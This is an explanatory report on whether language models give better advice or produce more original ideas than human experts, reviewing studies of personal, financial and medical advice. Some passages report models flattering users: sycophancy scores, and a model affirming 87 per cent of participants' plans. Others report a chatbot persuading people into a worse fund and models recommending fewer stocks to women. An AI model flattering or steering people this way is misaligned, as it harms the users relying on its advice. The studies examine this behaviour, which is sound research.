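# Gaps between language models and human experts in giving advice and producing new ideas

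## What would it mean for a model to advise or innovate better than human experts?

Language models are AI systems trained to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and the newer versions also use tools such as web search and carry out multi-step tasks. They do especially well at checkable tasks, whose results people can test easily and objectively, such as a formal proof or a computer program that comes with tests. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review on the strengths and failures of these systems, recounts that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve old problems in mathematics and biology.

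Many people now claim that models still fall short of the best people at giving advice and at producing ideas that are new and worth having, and that these are the main deficits left. Several words in this claim have no settled meaning. The verdict depends on whether the model's rival is an average adult, the best tax lawyer in the country, or a whole research institute. "New" can mean new to the speaker or new to the world. Advice may also please the recipient without helping them.

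### How developers train a model

The basic training procedure is to give the model a stretch of text with the last word missing and have it predict that word. The model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The Yale Review essay gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" and "expected" should receive high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections inside it, to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. After enough rounds of training on books, web pages and transcripts, the model can write fluently on almost any subject.

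A model can write fluent text without giving useful replies, so developers train it further. Preference training moves a model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. For example, a worker might compare several replies to one prompt and pick the best, and the developer then trains the model on such choices. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards instead rewards attempts that pass an automatic test of correctness. A rater who reads a reply about pensions can judge whether it is clear and sensible, but cannot see how the client's finances look twenty years later. A confident tone does not help an answer pass an automatic test, but such tests exist only for tasks where somebody has been able to write one.

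### What counts as good advice

Advice is a recommendation to a particular person or organisation about what to do, given their aims and circumstances. Suppose a woman of 58 inherits some money and asks whether to pay off her mortgage or add to her pension. A good answer has to be accurate about tax rules, interest rates and early-repayment charges, and it has to fit her circumstances and aims. If she has no savings outside her pension and works on short contracts, advice that suits a salaried colleague of the same age may leave her unable to pay a bill. She may also care more about owning the house outright than about the expected return, or want to leave something to a son, and she may not have mentioned either.

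Advice can be correct in every sentence and still be bad because it doesn't suit the person who asked for it. It can also be warm and attentive but get the tax rule wrong. The client's aims are the hardest thing to get right, since people often state them badly or revise them once they see the options. An adviser who takes a client's first stated wish as final may only be flattering her, but overriding that wish replaces her aims with the adviser's own.

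An adviser therefore needs skills beyond knowledge of the subject. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks), lists two that any test of general ability should cover. They are knowing when to ask for help, which includes an awareness of the limits of one's own abilities, and forming an accurate picture of the user. The paper is about general intelligence rather than advice, but an adviser who never asks the woman about her savings shows neither skill.

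"Better advice" can also refer to different measurements. The client or other practitioners may rate the advice more highly, or the client may end up better off by her own standards. She sought advice to end up better off, and that is the slowest and most expensive of the three to measure.

### What counts as innovation

Open-ended innovation means producing a new and valuable idea, method or finding when nobody has specified the answer or how to reach it. This definition draws heavily on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who in *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody is known to have had it before. In her example, a twelve-year-old girl who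 has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to somebody knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

P-creativity interests psychologists because it involves a mind reaching a thought it has never had, but someone who wants a new drug or theorem needs H-creativity. P-creativity is hard to assess in language models because their training text covers so much of the written record that an observer can seldom show that an idea was absent from it. A model that produced the knitting image, for example, might be reproducing a line of Shakespeare. Tests of innovation therefore tend to focus on whether an idea is new to the world. Even that is hard to establish, since a literature search can find a predecessor but cannot prove that there was none.

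Novelty alone is also easy to produce. Boden (2009) pointed out in *Computer Models of Creativity* that a computer can endlessly combine familiar concepts in new ways, and that the hard part is getting it to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are interesting. Machines produced things new to the world before language models existed. Boden cites an AI program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field.

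New ideas differ in depth as well. Boden distinguishes three kinds. Combination joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploration finds out what an established style of thought allows, and transformation changes one of the style's rules. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have thought of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, and a whole branch of chemistry followed. Such changes are rare, and by Boden's account even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. A critic who demands transformation from a model is setting a standard that nearly all working scientists fail.

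Value is harder to define than novelty. Boden notes that philosophers of science have tried and failed to say precisely what makes a theory simple or elegant, and that whether a finding is interesting depends on the other theories of the day. Contemporaries reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. The same difficulty is central to RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025). According to the commentary, it is not very hard to produce a correct result, since one can chain a few well-known facts together, but it is hard to produce an interesting and important one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) left creativity out of their ten basic mental faculties partly because they doubt that anyone can isolate and score it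 objectively.

The difficulty varies by field. Where people can state clearly what they want, a program can apply that standard by itself. Boden's examples are a program that locates leaks in oil pipelines and others that help design new molecules. When programs evolved images, however, a person had to pick the best ones in each generation.

### Better than which people?

The lowest standard in common use is an ordinary adult. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and rating it by the share of them it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". These are reasonable baselines for general intelligence but weak ones for advice, because few people with a legal problem would take it to a randomly chosen adult. The word "superhuman" is sometimes used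 for this lower standard too. Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, finds superhuman performance in some complex jobs, but says explicitly that he means better than most humans.

The choice of yardstick can reverse a headline. In a test of verbal creativity that the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most – but not all – humans* describes, each participant names ten words that are as different from one another as possible. The language models in the study outscored people of average creativity. Highly creative people outscored the models by a clear margin, and the gap widened among the top 25 per cent of participants and again among the top 10 per cent. "AI beats humans" and "humans beat AI" would both have been fair summaries. (The test also rewards distance between words and has no means of measuring whether an idea is worth having.)

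Morris and colleagues offer a finer scale, with percentiles based only on adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" system at least at the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso") at least at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists.

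Their "Expert" label is stricter than the everyday sense of the word. In ordinary usage, a model is expert-level if it does as well as a typical qualified practitioner on the same task under the same conditions, which puts it near the middle of the profession. It is superhuman only if it is reliably better than the best human experts.

Those two standards are further apart than they look. Suppose advice could be scored on a single scale, and a model's advice sat at the 90th percentile of practising experts. The model would beat one randomly chosen expert 90 per cent of the time. To beat the best of ten random experts, it would have to beat all ten, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Even against the best of seven, it would lose slightly more often than it won.

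| Model's percentile among experts | Beats one random expert | Beats the best of ten | Beats the best of a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 90th | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99th | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The relevant column depends on the work. Someone who consults one accountant would usually do better with a model at the 90th percentile of the profession, because her accountant is probably below that level. The right-hand columns fit research better. If a hundred groups attack a problem and one solves it, the other ninety-nine add little, so a model that beats nine researchers in ten may still contribute nothing the field would not have had anyway.

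For simplicity, the arithmetic treats the experts as independent draws and the model's quality as fixed. But Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when a task is repeated, so a model with a high average may still give occasional terrible answers, which is a serious problem in an adviser. The arithmetic also assumes that somebody can tell which of the ten experts is best. A client who can't is in effect choosing one at random.

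Studies seldom measure performance at the top of the scale. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the human sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A trial with fifty financial planners provides good evidence about the typical planner but very little about the best one in the country. Such evidence can show that a model is expert-level, but it can hardly ever show whether a model is superhuman.

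A model can also be compared with a team or institution, which is a higher standard than the best individual. The top of OpenAI's scale of AI progress includes AI that does the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) contrasted this with DeepMind's scale, which has no such level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard, reserving "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That is a remote standard for a chatbot, but institutions are a natural comparison for both advice and innovation, since a hospital patient often gets the judgement of several specialists and new drugs come from companies.

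Tools complicate all these comparisons. Genewein and colleagues limit their hypothetical experts to 2010 technology, because experts who could use the latest AI would improve along with it, raising the standard AI has to meet. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have tools, but suggest it depends on the task. For someone seeking advice today, the realistic alternative to using a model alone is often consulting an expert who also uses one.

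### Why advice and innovation belong together

Advising and innovating both require choosing among options that nobody has listed, unlike chess, where a program can list the legal moves, or an exam that offers four answers to pick from. The owner of a failing restaurant could raise prices, find a partner, move, change the menu or close, and the best course may be one that neither she nor her adviser has thought of. A researcher looking for a problem to work on is in much the same position. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complains that the hardest tests for models consist of very difficult questions with clear, closed answers, whereas breakthroughs come from asking new questions.

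Feedback is poor in both cases too. The restaurant owner learns in a year or two how her choice turned out, but she never learns how the others would have. A scientific idea may take decades to evaluate. Experts often disagree in the meantime, which limits any test that relies on their opinion. Morris and colleagues expected open-ended tasks to be hard to turn into benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI systems, but thought such tasks would resemble real work more closely than the usual measures do.

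Advising and innovating are similar only up to a point. Good advice is often unoriginal, such as paying off credit-card debt first or seeing a doctor about a mole. Advisers also have less room for failure. A research group can discard ninety-nine bad ideas if it recognises the hundredth as good, but an adviser whose clients end up badly off one time in ten is dangerous. A model could therefore be strong in one and weak in the other. The Yale Review essay gives a more general reason to test them separately, which is that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in current AI systems. For example, a top bar exam score is better evidence of how well a young lawyer will do the job than of how well a model will.

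### Three claims in one

An early complaint about innovation came from Eunice Yiu, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. She said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that language models can summarise existing knowledge, much as writing does, but struggle to innovate on it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that have memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single discovery by noticing connections within it. He argued that a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice, for instance, that two different things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. An economics blogger reprinted his question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). The blogger had quipped in 2023 that models probably had made such discoveries and that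 nobody had asked them, but was less sure by 2025.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered differently that spring, saying that top scientists credited the company's new o3 and o4-mini models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". The RAND commentary quoted him, but its author remained doubtful, having found no case of a language model reaching a new conceptual discovery on the scale of Kekulé's ring. Later results have weakened Patel's version of the charge. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and faster methods of multiplying matrices. People can check both results, so a narrower complaint is still possible about ideas whose worth is a matter of judgement.

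The claim that models lag behind experts in giving advice has less precedent in earlier work. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on business strategy, comes close by sorting strategic tasks into those that language models perform reliably and those for which human thinking remains indispensable. But it does not classify advice in general as a weakness.

The common claim combines three statements, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others:

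1. There is a gap in advice: people with a real decision to make would do better with a good human expert than with a model.
2. There is a gap in innovation: the best human experts produce ideas that are newer, more valuable or both, when nobody has set the question in advance.
3. These are the main gaps left.

Testing the first two statements requires a stated standard for comparison. A model might give better financial advice than a typical planner but worse advice than an excellent one, so whether the first statement is true would depend on what "good" means. Testing them also requires giving the model and the expert the same conditions, including the same information about the client and the same access to tools and time.

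The third is a comparison with everything else that models do badly, so it could fail even if the other two held. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists novel explanations and understanding other people's minds and feelings among the things that are difficult for current models. It also lists common sense, updating knowledge, flexible thinking and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking), so the abilities behind advice and innovation are two weaknesses among several on that list. The items also overlap. If a model gives sound advice nineteen times and cites a non-existent regulation the twentieth, one person will record a gap in advice and another a lack of reliability. Whether advice ranks among the "main" deficits will therefore depend partly on how such errors are classified.

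## Is personal and financial advice from models better than advice from people?

People often rate a model's advice on everyday problems more highly than advice from untrained strangers. There is less evidence comparing models with professional advisers, and it is less favourable to models. One large trial followed up with people weeks after a model advised them, but it did not include human advisers, so it does not show whether models or people help more.

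Researchers have asked people to rate advice, recorded whether they followed it, and tried to measure whether following it helped them. People can like and follow advice that harms them. For example, a client may like her adviser, put her savings into a high-fee fund he recommends, and retire poorer than she would have without him.

### Which advice do people rate more highly?

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with human replies on r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for help with self-discipline. They collected 1,000 top posts asking for advice, screened out crises and other unsuitable cases, and sampled 50 of the remaining 300. For each post, they took the human comment with the highest vote score and another at the 90th percentile of its thread. Both models then replied to each post under the same instructions.

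Raters saw the four replies without labels. They scored each one from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as whether it was likely to work, whether it fitted the person's situation, and whether they would go back to the same source for advice. They also ranked the four replies separately for overall effectiveness and likely long-term benefit. Both models ranked above the top-voted human comment, and the gap was wider in the long-term ranking. Raters recognised the models' replies as AI more readily than the human ones but still preferred them.

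The study included GPT-4o because many users asked OpenAI to bring it back after GPT-5 launched. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), even though GPT-5 was more advanced and did better on standard benchmarks. Higher benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee advice that raters prefer. However, the comparison used 50 posts about self-discipline, so it is weak evidence of how the two models would handle other questions, such as one about an inheritance.

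The raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be". The raters only judged the replies. The human replies came from forum users commenting on strangers' posts, so the study did not compare models with expert advisers. None of the four sources of advice could ask the person questions before answering, although asking questions is a large part of an adviser's work. Some of the threads may also have been in the models' training data, since the posts ran from April 2022 to April 2024 and GPT-4o's training text ran to October 2023.

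A second study (the two had 210 participants in total) suggests that some of the gap came from wording and completeness. In this study, a model identified what was missing from replies and lightly revised them. Raters then ranked the revised human comments first for overall quality and the revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. If light editing can make a forum comment about as good as a model's reply, the forum user's underlying advice was probably not much worse.

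In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions. They found expert advice more readable and more trustworthy, and thought it less likely to mislead someone who knows little about money. Its advantage in overall quality was small, at 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of expert advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI advice about 58 per cent of the time.

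The same participants found advice from an online community easier to read than AI advice but thought its source less knowledgeable. They rated the community no higher than the AI on overall quality or trust. In both studies, then, models did at least as well as forum users overall, and in the one that included expert advice, the experts did slightly better.

### Do people follow the advice they like?

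Some studies find that people strongly prefer human advice, while others find that they accept AI advice just as readily. To explain the conflict, a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both ratings and behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. One group first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant from Prolific, a website where people take part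 in research for pay, and a third decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

Participants rated the model far above the human advisers. The effect size was 0.89 for the quality of the advice, so by the same bell-curve reasoning the model would be rated higher in about 74 per cent of random pairings. The effect sizes for trustworthiness and rationality were 0.92 and 0.98. People who had talked to the model gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those without advice, but the differences between these amounts were not statistically significant.

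The study could have missed a modest fall in giving, so it does not prove that advice had no effect. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more given by the model group than by the group without advice.

The chat transcripts help explain why such different conversations ended in similar decisions. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 65. The model also gave more facts about the charity and justified its recommendations more often. But when advisers named an amount, the averages were almost the same, at £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers asked the model the donation question outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it moved towards what the participants already had in mind. By the researchers'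 coding, 87 per cent of the model's chats affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers' chats.

The human advisers set a low standard because they had no training, knew nothing about the person beforehand, and wrote only about as much as fits in a long text message. Only 64 per cent of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, although the main results held among those who did. The donation figures also can't show who advised better, because nobody can say what the right donation was.

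In investment experiments at City St George's, University of London, most participants said they preferred a human adviser to an AI one, but recommendations from both influenced their decisions equally. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс describes the study, which appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of AI does not reduce its influence on people"). After stating their preference, the more than 1,250 participants made an investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change their decision, with real money at stake.

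Two earlier experiments at the same university used a similar design, and Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster written with Andreas Kappes, explains how the researchers measured influence. They used a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (recommendation − first decision)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their initial choice towards the recommendation, so 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, someone who plans to invest £40, is advised to invest £60, and settles on £50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. Participants slightly preferred human advisers on average, scoring about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and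 100 a strong preference for a human. However, those with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured.

Neither the poster nor the news report names the AI model or gives the human advisers' qualifications. The experiments provide evidence about how people respond to a source of advice, but they don't establish whose recommendations were better.

Following advice can also leave people worse off. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when an AI chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers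 with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively. How often people follow advice therefore measures the adviser's influence, which benefits the client only if the advice is sound.

### Are people better off weeks later?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran a randomised trial on this question with 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

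The researchers tested eight versions of the advice conversation, varying whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for actionable advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and survey answers. They assigned a ninth group to talk with the same model about hobbies and interests. This control group separates the effect of discussing a personal problem from the effect of a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. Participants reported their mood and well-being before the chat, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95 per cent returned for the last session.

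At that point, 75.6 per cent of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, even though their conversations contained much less advice. Much of the 75.6 per cent may therefore reflect how readily people report following any suggestion, and the study relied on participants' own reports. Even among people whose problems they or an automated grader had placed in the most severe category, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

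The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. It lowered well-being for a time, perhaps because talking about a personal problem for twenty minutes is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. People whose model had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 against 73.6 per cent) and later reported higher well-being than people whose model did not.

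The null result may have occurred because the advice was too general to help, or because good advice, such as retraining for another job, can take longer than three weeks to help. A single conversation may also be too small an event to change a general measure of well-being, whoever gives the advice. A careers adviser or counsellor might have produced the same result in the same twenty minutes, but the trial had no such group for comparison. It also had no group who talked to nobody, so both the advice and the hobby chat might have been better or worse than no conversation.

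Dangerous advice is an unlikely explanation. The researchers screened every message with a filter built on the judgements of licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors. When they reviewed the flagged messages by hand, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09 per cent of all the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. But avoiding danger is a low standard for advice, and the public version of GPT-4o did not have this filter.

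### How can economists score a lifetime of financial advice?

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a client's pension turns out, because waiting forty years to see the result is impractical. The simulation used a life-cycle model, an economic model of how a person should spend, save and invest from the start of working life until death.

The person in such a model tries to get as much satisfaction as possible from spending over a whole lifetime. Satisfaction from spending an amount c in one year has the form

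u(c) = c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

where γ (gamma) measures how much the person dislikes risk and unevenness. The model adds up the expected satisfaction from each year, giving less weight to later years and allowing for the chance of dying before they arrive. Each extra dollar in a year adds less than the one before, so the person benefits from spreading spending out.

For example, suppose γ is 2 and somebody spends $20,000 one year and $60,000 the next. If we ignore the discount on the later year, the formula gives the same total satisfaction for spending $30,000 in each year, which is $20,000 less overall. This is why the theory recommends saving during good years, drawing on savings after a job loss and spending them gradually in retirement.

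Choukhmane and colleagues scored the advice as follows:

1. They built a simulated economy from US data on incomes, unemployment, taxes and investment returns. People in it start work at 22, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most. They can put their savings into safe bonds, a diversified stock fund, individual stocks, or alternatives such as gold and cryptocurrency.
2. They asked 1,000 US adults, a demographically representative sample, to describe their finances to a model in their own words and request advice on spending and investing.
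3. For a simulated person at a given age, they drew at random a request from somebody of similar age, income and employment status. They replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own and sent it to the model.
4. They used the model again to turn its written advice into numbers for spending, saving and each type of investment.
5. The simulated person followed those numbers for a year. Random events then determined her returns, pay and employment, and the process began again for the next year.
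6. They compared the resulting lives with the theory's optimal choices and with how the survey respondents actually managed their money.

The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar ones. The advice would have moved most respondents closer to the theory's recommendations. Many of them had little saved, whereas nearly every simulated person over 30 who followed the advice had a sizeable buffer. More than 99 per cent of the simulated people invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their share of stocks after about age 45. Gold, cryptocurrency and individual stocks received only a few per cent each. The replies also covered matters that people had left out. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of respondents mentioned liquidity (how easily they could get at their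 money), compared with 83 per cent of the replies.

The model's advice was worse where a good plan has to respond to events. After a job loss, it called for cutting spending too sharply, even when people had savings they could use. It also failed to rebalance portfolios. If someone holds $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds and the stocks double, stocks grow from 60 to 75 per cent of the total. An investor who wants to keep her original level of risk would sell some stocks, but the recommended portfolios drifted with the market. In retirement, people who followed the advice spent too little of their savings.

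Some of these failures came from how the questions were worded. The researchers also tried an "academic" request, in which they gave the model full details of the person and the economy, asked for regulated professional advice and mentioned the relevant theory. Spending became smoother and the model relied less on rules of thumb, but rebalancing did not improve. Few clients could write such a request, so a good adviser would have to ask them for the missing details. The simulation also gave the model no record of earlier advice. A planner who sees the same client every year, or a chatbot that remembers her, might handle changes better.

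The advice also depended on who wrote the request. MIT Sloan estimates that following advice written for people with low financial literacy would reduce wealth at age 60 by nearly $50,000, or about 4 per cent, with income and investment returns held constant. The wealth gap between following the advice given to women and the advice given to men was nearly $60,000, also about 4 per cent. To find out why the investment advice differed, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women asked, and the rest from the model recommending fewer stocks when the writer was a woman. Choukhmane and colleagues note that earlier research found both kinds of gender difference in advice from human financial advisers.

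More wealth at retirement is not always better, since a cautious person may reasonably accept a lower return. The life-cycle benchmark has a similar limit because it scores advice against a standard set of aims. It would count slow spending in retirement as a mistake even for someone who wants to leave money to her son. It also assumes that people follow the advice exactly, and it includes no human adviser. The simulation is good evidence that a model would improve many people's finances if they followed its advice, but it can't show whether a human planner would improve them more.

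### How do models compare with professional financial advisers?

Most of the models tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional financial advisers did, according to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, and an investor who followed the models could miss out on up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

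However, the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. If £100,000 grows at 6 per cent a year for 20 years, an annual fee of half a percentage point reduces the final sum by about £29,000. A client may therefore gain little by paying an adviser unless he also helps in other ways, such as stopping her from selling everything during a crash.

The professionals' lead before fees is consistent with experts' slightly higher ratings for financial advice, and with the simulation, in which the model got the standard principles right but adjusted poorly to events. But the King's comparison covers only the choice of investments, which is one part of financial advice, and £42,000 is the upper end of the estimated loss.

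### What can these comparisons show?

| Study | Model | Human adviser | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Reddit users | Blinded ratings |
| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Other research participants | Ratings and donations |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | None | Following and later well-being |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | None | Simulated lifetime finances |
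| King's Business School | Several models | Professional advisers | Recommended portfolios |

The studies in which models won most clearly compared them with untrained people. A model whose advice beats a top-voted Reddit comment might outperform most counsellors or rank near the bottom of the profession, so this result does not show that it would beat a typical counsellor, let alone the best one.

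The trial that measured later well-being had no human adviser, so its null result does not show that a human would have done better than a model. That conclusion would require a group with a qualified human adviser to gain more under the same conditions.

Many people have no realistic access to the best human advisers. Industry surveys cited by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that more than half of adults in the US and the UK have asked a model for financial guidance, which may already exceed the share who consult a human financial adviser. Someone who would otherwise have asked a friend, or nobody, can benefit from a model even if its advice is worse than a good planner's. That is a reason to use the model, but it doesn't show how the model compares with experts.

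## How do models compare with doctors, lawyers and business advisers?

Models now outscore typical doctors on many written medical cases, and in 2026 a Google system also outscored them in video consultations with actors playing patients. In a study of real patients, a model's diagnoses were about as good as the doctors', but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and better value for money. There is less evidence on teaching, law and business, and most of it covers short replies or finished documents, which are only part of an adviser's work.

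### How does a rubric turn advice into a score?

Much of the medical evidence relies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually written by experts, for scoring an answer. A prominent example is HealthBench (2025), which OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to TechRound. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. An answer gains up to 10 points for each criterion it meets, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. OpenAI uses another model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria the answer meets.

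The score is the points earned, minus penalties, divided by the points available, and negative totals count as zero. In an invented example, a 60-year-old man writes that his left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks which painkiller to take.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of a possible blood clot and tells him to see a doctor today | +10 | +10 | 0 |
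| Tells him to call an ambulance if he has chest pain or trouble breathing | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Asks what other medicines he takes | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Suggests massaging the calf | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total, out of a possible 25 | | 12 | 12 |

Both replies score 12 ÷ 25, or 0.48, but they fail in different ways. Reply A tells him to see a doctor but also recommends a massage that could dislodge a clot. Reply B doesn't explain that the swelling itself is urgent. An average score over thousands of conversations doesn't show these differences.

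A rubric also gives points for stating things explicitly, so a doctor who considers the man's other medicines but doesn't mention them loses the five points. This may partly explain why doctors score lower than one might expect on tests that other doctors wrote.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI checked the automatic grader, GPT-4.1, against doctors and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. A test built from doctors' opinions can't show that a grader is much better than that. In September 2024, doctors could still improve older models' answers by editing them, although answers that doctors wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors.

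The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor built around the questions that clinicians themselves ask. *HealthBench Professional* covers advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research, and at least three physicians wrote and reviewed the rubrics for each example. The scores, out of 100, appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

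| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The specialised product scored 15 points higher than the physicians, while the general-purpose models ranged from slightly above them to clearly below. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the ranking on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page with 60.5. The scoring deducts points for long answers, so a model can't get a high score just by mentioning everything.

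The choice of cases probably lowered the models' scores. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the test over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. But OpenAI designed the test and used it to evaluate its own product, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

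### Do models diagnose better than doctors from written records?

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 with physicians in several experiments. In the first, o1-preview suggested diagnoses for 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78 per cent of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52 per cent. Since the cases were public, the model might have memorised some of them. It did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5 per cent, against 79.8 per cent for earlier cases), but the difference was not statistically significant.

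The researchers also tested decisions about what to do next for the patient, which is closer to advice. o1-preview's median score was 86 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for physicians using ordinary reference sources. Physicians who could consult the older GPT-4 scored 41 per cent, about the same as GPT-4 alone. The comparison used only five cases, and the physicians' scores came from an earlier study.

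The preprint's claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" overstates its results. On six other diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over physicians was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

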